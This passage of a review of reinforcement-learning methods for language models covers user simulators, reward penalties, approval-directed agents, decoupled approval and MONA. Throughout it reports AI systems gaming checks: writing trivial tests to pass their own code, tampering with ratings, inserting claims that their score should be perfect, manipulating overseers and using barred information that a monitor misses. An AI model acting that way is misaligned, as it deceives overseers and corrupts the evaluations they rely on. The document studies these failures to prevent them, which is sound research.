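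They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the assistants. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some who used CollabLLM found that it asked for information they had already given.

### The simulated user is a model of the world

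A simulated user plays the same role for an assistant as a dynamics model does for a robot, so the assistant can exploit errors in the simulation in the same way. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that agrees with the assistant's mistakes. An assistant can learn to win this user's approval without completing the task.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of user simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two AI judges scored each whole conversation.

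With the role-playing user, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, about chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing user. The role-playing user had been too cooperative and predictable to prepare an assistant for people who are vague or change direction.

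The judges may also be part of the problem. The role-play assistant scored higher than the untrained one with the realistic simulator too, 72.9 against 60.9, yet people saw no improvement. Training did not make the assistant worse for people either, so the extra optimization was wasted but did not lower true quality, as it does in the overoptimization curves.

Using a larger role-playing model didn't help significantly. Giving the model varied personalities helped significantly, but not enough to match the simulator trained on real messages, which also improved with size. CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-playing model, yet people preferred the resulting assistant on the same three kinds of writing. The two studies used different assistants and rewards. CollabLLM's reward checked results against a reference solution, which may have limited the effect of a flattering simulator.

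Training a simulator against a detector, a network that tries to tell simulated users from real ones, can make the simulator more realistic. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did this for a mental health chatbot. Role-playing models had been unrealistically compliant and so had hidden the chatbot's failures. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between failure rates with simulated and real users was 0.53 for a simulator trained only to imitate users, and 0.82 after two rounds of training against the detector. Zhu and colleagues used the simulator to evaluate chatbots and left training a chatbot on it to future work.

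Training the simulator adds another learned score, which may have its own errors. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when an AI judge can't distinguish it from a real user, and warns that the simulator may learn to exploit what the judge misses instead of learning human behaviour. A cruder failure occurred in *OdysSim* (2026), which trains models to simulate people. In social conversations, the model inserted statements that its relationship score should be perfect, and the judge rewarded them. The researchers detected such tricks in 20–25% of cases until a penalty brought the rate close to zero.

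*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats errors in simulators and reward models as one problem. It proposes training a policy to find the largest exploit, then correcting the learned model and repeating the process.

### Four replies and an averaged reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether longer training conversations reduce reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. They measured quality with MindEval, a separate benchmark in which an AI judge rates ten-turn counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

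Training first used single replies. The learned score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one to a list. A judge then checks each new reply against the list:

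reward = learned score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Two other AI judges' ratings of the same conversations also fell without the penalties and ended higher with them.

Multi-turn training might have made the penalties unnecessary. A reward model that sees "Okay" at the start of every earlier reply could mark down the next one for repetition. In this version, the policy wrote up to four replies, and another language model wrote the patient's messages between them. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward for the whole run was the average:

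R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

Training compared this average with those of other runs from the same starting point, and reinforced every reply in the run by the same amount. The results resembled those of single-turn training. MindEval scores stayed high with penalties, but without them rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising.

Dynalize listed 13 habits during the multi-turn run, some of them familiar from single-turn training:

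- Three involved unearned praise, inflated praise of the patient's insight, and needless reassurance before changing the subject.
- Three concerned questions: asking several at once, forcing a choice between two interpretations, and closing with a stock question.
- Four added padding, by elaborating on the patient's own plan, repeating what the patient had said, hedging simple requests, or commenting on the direction of the conversation.
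- Two turned the conversation into a numbered procedure or a menu of suggestions.
- The last was a reply that didn't follow from the patient's message.

The longer horizon didn't remove these habits because averaging the scores of four replies doesn't cancel an error that all four share. If opening with "Okay" adds 0.4 to the score of every reply, it also adds 0.4 to the average.

The training still took later replies into account. Suppose ordinary replies score 0.5 each, and an opening question scores only 0.2 but raises the next three replies to 0.7. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.575, so training favours the question. But the reward didn't include any judgment of whether the conversation as a whole had helped the patient. The study therefore shows that planning over a flawed score for each reply doesn't fix the score. It doesn't test a reward for the outcome, although Suh and colleagues'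 result shows that AI judges can overrate whole conversations too.

It also can't show whether the policy learned hacks that need several turns. The judge checked replies one at a time, and the instructions for proposing penalties asked only for habits recognizable in a single reply. If a counsellor encouraged dependence early on so that its later replies would score well, that habit could have been left off the list of penalties.

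Correcting the reward model directly didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits from the single-turn run. A new policy again raised the learned score, mostly through different habits, and quality eventually fell.

### One score per task or one per step

Training for long tasks has to divide credit among many actions. Baldo and colleagues score every reply but compute one advantage for the whole run, while Suh and colleagues start from a single score for the whole conversation. REFUEL and CollabLLM can credit a particular reply because they compare what happens after different replies at the same point in the conversation.

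A shared advantage can reinforce mistakes. If an agent makes a wrong change, corrects it and finishes the task, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. *LOGIGEN* (2026) addresses this for agents that serve simulated customers by editing a company's database. It avoids rewards from AI judges on the ground that an agent can learn to hold convincing conversations without making the right changes. A program instead compares the final database with the correct one, and the advantage of each turn is

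A(turn) = A(run) + min(progress, 0)

Progress is how much closer a turn brings the database to its target, minus a fixed penalty if the turn breaks a rule. A turn with negative progress gets a lower advantage than the rest of the run, but positive progress earns no bonus, because a turn can make progress without being the best one available. In a run with an advantage of 1, a turn with progress of −0.25 still has an advantage of 0.75, so the correction weakens the reinforcement of a mistake but doesn't always reverse it.

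An 8-billion-parameter agent learned faster and finished more tasks with this correction than with a shared advantage. The benefit was smaller at 32 billion parameters. But the method works only when the correct final database is known. If only preferences are available, a learned judge would have to score each step, and the judges in AgentProcessBench became less accurate as runs grew longer.

Even with an exact reward, planning had little advantage over imitating successful runs. The smaller agent completed 71.8% of benchmark tasks after reinforcement learning and 72.1% after copying 20,000 runs that had passed the database check. The larger agent completed 79.5% and 77.5%, respectively. Reinforcement learning had started from only about 3,000 demonstrations, so exploration made up for having far fewer examples to copy.

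## The case for and against approval-directed agents

The methods for long conversations get their foresight by scoring what happens in later turns. In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, proposed leaving the foresight to the overseer. What he called an approval-directed agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

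a = argmax E[overseer's rating of a after long thought]

Christiano's approval-directed agent, like TAMER, acts greedily on a learned judgment. But TAMER predicts the key press that a trainer will give within a second or so, while Christiano's agent predicts a verdict that the overseer may never have time to reach.

Researchers have debated this proposal mostly in essays and their comment sections, so both sides rely more on reasoning and hypothetical examples than on experiments.

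### Rating actions that nobody has time to rate

One objection to approval-directed agents is that an overseer who can recognise a good action could choose it without the agent. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's essay, answers that the rating is hypothetical. The agent learns from the few actions the overseer does rate to predict how the overseer would rate others. One person can therefore oversee many agents at once, and the imagined overseer can spend far longer on each decision than would be worthwhile in real life.

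The agent is uncertain how the overseer will rate its actions, so ratings have to reflect how much is at stake as well as which action is best. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

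### Why errors might do less harm

Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to do careless work if a tired overseer barely looked at the proposed actions before rating them. He expected people to notice this soon, unless the ratings also favoured hiding it. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people who found it would change the goal. When told to switch off, an agent with a goal may calculate that it would achieve more by staying on, while an approval-directed agent shuts down if the overseer would rate shutting down highest.

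Christiano also wanted to avoid locking in design decisions. A designer who builds in a goal must also decide how the agent weighs evidence and compares risks, and the agent may never correct mistakes in those choices on its own. An approval-directed agent can revise its own design, or even accept a new overseer, whenever the current overseer would approve. One critic warned that a manipulator who persuaded the overseer just once to hand over the role would control every later decision.

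The third advantage is that the overseer needs to know less. Judging outcomes could require evaluating the whole future of the world, whereas judging an action requires only as much knowledge and thought as the agent has. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and given its evidence there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in the first. An overseer with the same evidence will also prefer the first box, without knowing where the diamond is. People could therefore start with a weak agent and a human overseer, then use the agent to help them judge a stronger one. Christiano's scheme for doing this repeatedly is called iterated amplification. It works only if AI assistants can help people understand everything the stronger agent knows, which he treated as an open question.

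### The weaker of two abilities

Christiano wrote that the main limit is that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so its decisions can't be better than the weaker of the two is able to judge. In chess, such an agent plays moves that the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

Christiano later gave a harder case, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can either approve the design anyway and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up every design that depends on such arguments.

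In a small simulated test reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), agents trained on approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with a perfect overseer, but only 11.9% of the time with the best learned overseer. The researchers saw no reward hacking with that learned overseer. The agents instead failed by not doing the task, which is the gentle kind of failure Christiano had predicted. These were pilot runs on a reduced budget, and more training might narrow the gap.

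### Every approval function has a matching reward

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, published a detailed case against training agents on approval. He argued that an agent can be competent over long periods only if the approval for each action reflects its later effects, and that such approval favours the same behaviour as some long-run reward.

His proof is short. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. For any such function, define the reward

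R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Once the task is over, the last term is zero. A planner that maximizes the total of R makes the same choices as a greedy agent using M.

The reason becomes clear when the rewards are added up. Each reward subtracts the best score available at the next step, and the next reward adds back the score of the action actually taken there. The return is therefore

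M(first action) − discounted sum of later shortfalls

where a shortfall is the gap between the best-scored action and the one the agent took. A planner can always keep the later shortfalls at zero by taking the best-scored actions. The highest return available after action a is then exactly M(s, a), which makes M the optimal Q-function of R.

The travel assistant's choices can serve as a test. Suppose the overseer judges the first moves as before and the second moves correctly, at 2 for the cheaper booking and −2 for the expensive one, and that there is no discounting. The formula gives these rewards:

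| First move | Judgment | Reward for first move | Reward for second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: book the requested flight | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| D: search on | 1.8 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B: alter the budget record | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

The totals equal the judgments, so the planner and the greedy agent both choose D. However, altering the record earns the highest first reward because it leads to a state whose only option scores −2. The second reward then removes the extra points. A greedy agent given these rewards would alter the record, so the conversion is safe only for an agent that adds up the rewards from every step.

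Ngo concluded that looking far ahead is as useful to an agent trained on M as to one trained on R, because both need to work out which actions lead to good results later. Short-sighted training therefore does not guarantee short-sighted thinking. Most of his critics accepted this. How much planning goes on inside trained networks is an empirical question.

### What the equivalence leaves open

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote *MONA*, accepted the proof but thought it missed the main reason for using approval. A planner trained on approval converted exactly into rewards would be no more dangerous than the greedy agent. Its job would only be harder, because the conversion discards the overseer's work in deciding which actions deserve credit. But in practice people write or give rewards directly, and Shah claimed that small errors in such rewards can favour catastrophic behaviour, while small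 errors in approval rarely do.

Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that the equivalence holds even for meaningless scores. If every action in every state is given a random score and an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal too. Yet the agent would act haphazardly and have no tendency to gather power. The existence of a matching reward function therefore doesn't show that approval shares the dangers of the reward functions people actually write.

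The travel example illustrates Shah's point. If the overseer overrates the expensive booking by 5 points but still rates altering the record at −0.5, the greedy agent never reaches the state where the mistake would matter. The same 5-point mistake in the reward for the second move would raise B's total to 4.5, so the planner would alter the record.

Ngo answered that one small mistake in the process that produces approval scores can change a great many of them. If the overseer rated the alteration by forecasting the booking, overrating the booking by 5 points would also raise the alteration's score to about 4.5, and the greedy agent would then alter the record as well. The protection in the example depends on the overseer objecting to the alteration itself, whatever follows from it.

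Shah's example was a well-known boat-racing agent that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. He said a person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo's example was an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever will lead to more berries, and predicts correctly, the agent earns approval for acquiring resources and power as a means to more berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo replied that such an overseer could equally well give it a low reward.

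Shah also argued that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards, citing the work on COACH. The key-press experiments partly support him, because Knox and Stone's mountain-car agents failed when they added up ratings that people had given to greedy agents. But those trainers weren't trying to give rewards that could be added up, and nothing in a mountain-car task resembles a catastrophe. The experiments show that treating approval as reward is risky, which is a narrower conclusion than Shah's.

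### Judging before the results are in

Ngo also thought approval would be hard to provide. AlphaGo's programmers needed only a rule for deciding who had won. To train it on approval, someone would have had to understand the merits of each move before AlphaGo could learn to play as well as it did, and Ngo guessed that this would have delayed the system by years or decades.

Everyday tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent sends an email, an overseer who gives rewards can score it 0 for now and wait for the reply. If the reply shows that the email worked, rewarding the agent then will reinforce its decision to send it. An overseer who gives approval has to rate the email before anyone has answered. Speeches and business ideas are also easier to judge once an audience or a market has responded.

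Shah answered that somebody has to predict consequences that are a century away, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback. The prediction can come from the overseer or from an agent whose idea of a good result nobody has verified. For shorter tasks, he suggested letting the agent finish, looking at what happened, and then rating each action separately.

Ngo called this arrangement semi-myopic. It removes much of the disadvantage but also much of the protection. Suppose an agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking that the final result is excellent. An overseer who waits for the result will rate all ten actions highly, and training will reinforce the whole deception, just as it would with a large reward for the final result. *MONA* avoids this by basing approval on what the overseer expects an action to lead to, without checking what it did lead to.

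### Manipulation through a forecast

Ngo doubted that even this was enough. He imagined an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and gets approval for each paragraph as it appears. The agent plans a novel that contains persuasive pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph opens a bestseller, the overseer has to forecast the rest of the book. If the forecast is detailed enough to contain the propaganda, it may sway the overseer into rating the first paragraph more highly, so the agent benefits from the propaganda before writing it.

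Ngo argued that if the forecast is too vague to contain the propaganda, it is also too vague for an overseer to use in supervising difficult work. An agent building a rocket may choose a bolt months before assembly, and an overseer can approve of that bolt only by foreseeing in detail how it will fit. Ngo thought engineering depends on exact details even more than persuasion does, so an overseer who could forecast well enough to supervise the rocket could probably also forecast well enough to be persuaded by the propaganda.

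This argument is strongest when the overseer forecasts by reproducing what the agent will later write. A human engineer, by contrast, can usually approve a bolt from its strength and the load it will carry, without imagining any of the agent's later messages. *MONA* later drew a similar line, saying that an overseer shouldn't consult a highly accurate simulation of the future, because that would bring back the incentive to arrange outcomes that only look good. It also accepts, citing Ngo, that every step toward a multi-step hack might look best to people.

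Evan Hubinger, another researcher, proposed instead training an agent to give the answer that the overseer would have given, and scoring it only on how closely the two answers match. Nobody then evaluates the consequences of the agent's own output, so a manipulative answer is rewarded only if the overseer would also have given it. Ngo thought this reasonable in theory but doubted that such agents could compete with ones trained by other methods.

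Ngo worried less about direct tampering. He agreed that a planner would seek out a later step where it could raise its own scores, and that a myopic agent would not. But he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover such an opportunity by accident, and that one that found it on purpose would already have dangerous aims, which were what needed to be prevented. He called this part of his case speculative. Cruder tricks have proved easier to find. For example, a model trained to simulate people learned to insert statements that its score should be perfect.

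### Whether people can judge without forecasting

By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah largely agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences will be. Ngo expected a useful overseer to judge an action by predicting its results and deciding how good they were. The overseer would then be estimating a Q-value mentally, and it would be better to look at the real results than to predict them.

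Shah thought people seldom work this way. They mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and think through consequences only when something is new. Most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach this view by adding up lives.

In the travel example, an overseer who believes that assistants mustn't alter budget records will give B a low score even while overrating the expensive flight. The rule protects against the error because it doesn't depend on the forecast. But such rules come from experience with familiar actions. If an agent invents a new kind of financial transaction, there may be no existing rule against it, and the overseer has to rely on a forecast again.

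Shah accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation by making the overseer more capable than the agent, through iterated amplification or through debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Ngo said he had also been assuming a more capable overseer, and still expected its judgments to depend on outcomes. Neither could say how such an overseer would reach its verdicts. Ngo preferred to add some approval to training that mostly rewards real results.

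### An agent that looks for the evaluator's mistakes

In the 2020 discussion, Turner was fairly optimistic about approval-directed agents. He argued that a dangerous policy would need many separately predicted judgments to favour it. In 2022 he made a different argument, which counted against both approval-directed agents and planners.

Turner considers a trained agent whose only aim is to find whatever gets the highest score from an evaluator. An option that fools the evaluator serves this aim as well as a good option with the same score, and better if it scores higher. The agent therefore has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. Ordinary selection among noisy scores also favours overrated options, but only by chance, whereas Turner's agent would study how the evaluator works to find them.

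He illustrated this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing what she would rate as working hard. At first, both children study. Then the second child realises that the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near him, so the child spends more time at the gym. A much cleverer child might find an argument so persuasive that the mother would give any plan the top rating. The child who cares about working hard can also be wrong about what that involves, but gains nothing by looking for such mistakes.

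An approval-directed agent, like the child who cares about ratings, has a reason to look for flaws in how it is judged. The overseer's long reflection never takes place, but the agent can look for flaws in a predicted verdict as well as in a real one. Turner also rejected the hope that overseer and agent could safely improve together. Checking a plan may normally be easier than producing one, but he thought this stops being true when the plan's author knows how the checker works and is trying to mislead it. He was about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. Both figures are his subjective estimates.

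Turner objected to any design meant to produce an agent whose aim is the evaluator's score. He didn't object to using an evaluator during training, since an agent rewarded for picking up diamonds may come to care about diamonds instead of the reward. He also didn't think a quantilizer would easily solve the problem, because the designer would still need a starting distribution that contains mostly good plans.

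Christiano had partly foreseen the problem in 2014. He suggested that the agent could also use the overseer's approval to choose its internal steps, such as which calculation to perform next. An agent built this way wouldn't look for errors in the ratings, because the overseer wouldn't approve of looking. A critic replied that this only moves the errors to the ratings of the internal steps.

### The matching problem with instilled values

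Shah called Turner's argument important but incomplete, because it examined only one of the two designs. Developers who want an agent that cares about diamonds directly have to instil that value, and they can instil the wrong one by mistake. They might reward the agent for producing what turn out to be pictures of diamonds. They might reinforce the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because it led to real diamonds, and end up with an agent that fills the world with quartz. A capable agent would pursue these mistaken values as energetically as Turner's agent pursues high scores.

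Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent with roughly the right values tries to avoid mistakes about them, whereas one that maximizes an evaluator's output seeks out the evaluator's mistakes. Shah replied that this difference appears only if the agent is considered apart from the people who built it. In Shah's view, the agent that likes pictures of diamonds is also working against its builders' wishes, and they have to make the instilled value robust just as they would an evaluator. A defender of Turner's view pointed out that the two agents still differ, since the one with mistaken values gains nothing by moving further from what people want, while one that fools its evaluator may score higher the more thoroughly it does so.

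Shah also saw an advantage in evaluators. Someone training an agent to value a particular stone has to decide whether to reward diamonds or sapphires, while an overseer who doesn't know which is better can give the highest rating to an action that leaves time to find out. An evaluator with errors can also be good enough if the agent can't find its errors, so its safety depends on how powerful the agent's search is.

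Experiments with best-of-n and beam search support the more modest part of Turner's case, that stronger selection against a fixed score finds more of its errors. The errors had an effect even though those systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. But the experiments didn't include an agent with instilled values, so we can't tell from them which design would fail more often.

### How large an action should be

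Turner thought the problem of fooling the evaluator should be mild if an approval-directed agent can choose only among a handful of actions, but he expected a clever agent to find texts that exploit the evaluator if an action can be a three-paragraph text. A writer with just two reasonable choices for each of 300 words can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different texts.

Although an approval-directed agent chooses greedily, comparing more actions makes it more likely to find one that fools the overseer, as with best-of-n sampling.

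A reader of Christiano's essay imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate the overseer's response to every possible action, and predicted that it would find a sequence of actions that brainwashes the overseer into approving. Christiano answered that this would happen only if the computer searched over whole sequences and the overseer rated each one as a unit. A search over individual actions would find only individual actions that win approval.

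Choosing greedily among whole plans is therefore the same kind of search that planners do. Suppose the travel assistant proposes complete plans, and the overseer rates each one from its description. The assistant compares "search on, then book a cheaper flight" with "alter the record, then book an expensive flight", the same sequences that the planner compared. It looks only one action ahead, but each action now contains the entire task. The overseer has an advantage over the planner's reward because the alteration appears in the description. But the description of a plan selected for its rating may present the alteration as a routine correction, and with enough candidate plans, at least one description is likely to convince the overseer.

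*MONA* leaves the step size to the designer, who can choose steps small enough that none has much effect on the world. An agent has fewer ways to undermine the evaluation with a single action than with a series of them, and a single action can't gradually lead it into situations that no person has experienced, where the overseer's judgment would be least reliable. The agent can still use hacks that fit within one step. In one coding task, an agent wrote a function that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer.

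Steps can also be too small, because an overseer can't say much about a single click. In a discussion of agents that use computers, Shah recommended steps of perhaps 100 actions of that size. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step, which should prevent many simple errors at little risk. An agent booking a restaurant might still open the wrong page when the overseer wasn't paying attention, but it could go back at the next step.

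With ten choices per click, a step of 100 clicks allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the million in the six-step search. The protection comes from how little harm 100 clicks can do, and from the overseer's chance to intervene before the next 100. In the travel example, 100 clicks might still be too many, since an assistant could alter the budget record and book the expensive flight within a single step. A designer who wants the overseer to judge the alteration separately has to end the step before the booking.

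## Experiments with myopic training on far-sighted approval

Both sides of the debate over approval-directed agents relied mainly on hypothetical examples. Two DeepMind projects instead trained agents that could interfere with how an overseer judged them. In the earlier project, the agents could change their own ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues wanted a training method that would give agents no reason to do so (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020).

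Acting greedily is not enough to prevent this. Suppose an agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to the rating it receives at that step. The overseer rates working at 1 and pressing the button at 0. The agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it presses the button, so even training with a horizon of one step teaches it to press the button.

### Rating one action while taking another

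Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent takes one, and the overseer rates the other, which the agent only proposes. Training then applies the COACH update to the proposed action instead of the one taken.

Suppose the agent works 90% of the time and presses the button 10% of the time. The button then adds an average of 1 point to the rating of either action. Ratings average 2 for working and 1 for pressing the button, so working stays ahead by the correct margin. In general, the added points don't change the average update, because they raise every action's average rating by the same amount and so don't favour any action.

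An overseer could get the same protection by rating each action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait for every rating. Decoupled approval lets the overseer rate proposed actions later, though the overseer has to judge them without ever seeing their results.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating in a given state. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent that persuaded its overseer to admire flattery would raise the rating of flattery but not of honest work.

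Even when the assumption holds, independent draws are not always enough. The policy changes during training, and when it favours the button, it is more likely both to press it and to propose pressing it. Ratings of the button therefore tend to arrive when the button is inflating them. This misled a version of the algorithm based on Q-learning until Uesato and colleagues added a correction that gives rarely proposed actions larger updates. In a small test problem, the corrected version favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

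### Apples and movable ratings

The main experiments used a simulated 3D world that stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode.

A network supplied the approval. It had learned accurate Q-values from an agent whose rewards were safe from interference, and it did nothing to penalize tampering. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return:

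| Training | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Long-run reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Long-run reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

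The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the same level.

Much of the reduction in tampering came from myopic training alone. Agents trained myopically on ordinary approval gathered apples as intended and tampered only when their route took them past the blocks, whereas agents trained on long-run reward put tampering ahead of the task. Myopic training might therefore be enough where opportunities to tamper are far from the route to the goal.

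The approval agents had an advantage because their ratings came from a network that had already learned the task. The results are also averages of only two runs per method.

The tampering detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

### The MONA objective

Decoupled approval deals with an action that corrupts its own rating. But in the travel example, the harm comes from altering the budget record early on, which makes a high score possible later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method for preventing this kind of multi-step reward hacking, was introduced in a paper Google DeepMind published in January 2025.

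Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

π(s) = argmax [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results.

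For the travel assistant, booking the requested flight scores 1 + 0, searching on scores 0 + 1.8, and altering the record scores 0 − 0.5, so training favours searching. If the assistant alters the record while exploring and then books the expensive flight, the mistaken reward of 3 reinforces the booking but not the alteration.

With exact rewards and perfect forecasts, the sum of the two terms is the optimal Q-value, so MONA finds an optimal policy. *MONA* also proves that if a less capable overseer's approval is the return that an expert would earn after the action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do better because it always takes the action with the highest estimate, while the expert, and any policy that imitates the expert, may habitually take another.

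### What the agent has an incentive to control

The central theorem concerns which variables the agent would gain by controlling. Its proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to something that training tells it to maximize. For an action at step i of a task with T steps, the theorem gives:

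ordinary training: all states sᵢ, …, s_T and all rewards rᵢ, …, r_T

MONA: only the state sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval at step i

Here sᵢ is the state that the action directly affects. Under ordinary training, altering the budget record leads to a new state, which leads to the expensive booking and its reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all three. Under MONA, the first action is not chosen to maximize the later reward, so that path disappears.

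Under MONA, the agent can still gain approval by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also describes only the incentives that training creates, so a trained model could pursue a multi-step hack for some other reason.

### Writing tests and then passing them

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let a later score reinforce earlier actions.

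In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. A frozen copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The score for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. This setup imitates people relying on an agent to help measure its own work.

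The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve its performance. They used 649 problems for training, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

With ordinary training, the measured score rose, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent had learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it often repeated one test and submitted code that returned a constant.

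The ordinary agent's tests began to narrow before its hacking was obvious. In a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

MONA earned a lower measured score but did better on the separate tests. Its agents also tried trivial tests during training, but the high score for passing them reinforced the code and not the choice of tests, so trivial tests didn't become more common.

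### Loan decisions and barred information

In another task, the same model had to judge synthetic loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarized each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A second model checked the summary and penalized any reference to nationality.

The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A higher average would be evidence that barred information was influencing the decisions.

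They ran each method with five seeds. Ordinary training exceeded the limit, while MONA roughly reached it. The monitor almost never penalized either, so its reports would not have revealed the difference. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. Performance fell sharply for the ordinary agent, which showed that nationality was influencing its decisions, but barely changed for the MONA agent.

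One experiment suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide its use of nationality. The researchers reversed the penalty's sign by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the results were much the same. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began.

Another experiment tested whether the hack needed both steps by having a frozen model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so most of the hack's effect came from the summaries. Later the agent did much better than the frozen model, which means its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

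A further experiment with language models was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, set up so that each valued the item more highly in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents explored such deals but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

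### A camera in a grid world

The third main task, Camera Dropbox, allows longer sequences of actions. An agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

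A far-sighted agent has an incentive to block the camera, because the second box is worth 1 point. The extra steps would outweigh that point only if there were more than 100 of them, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

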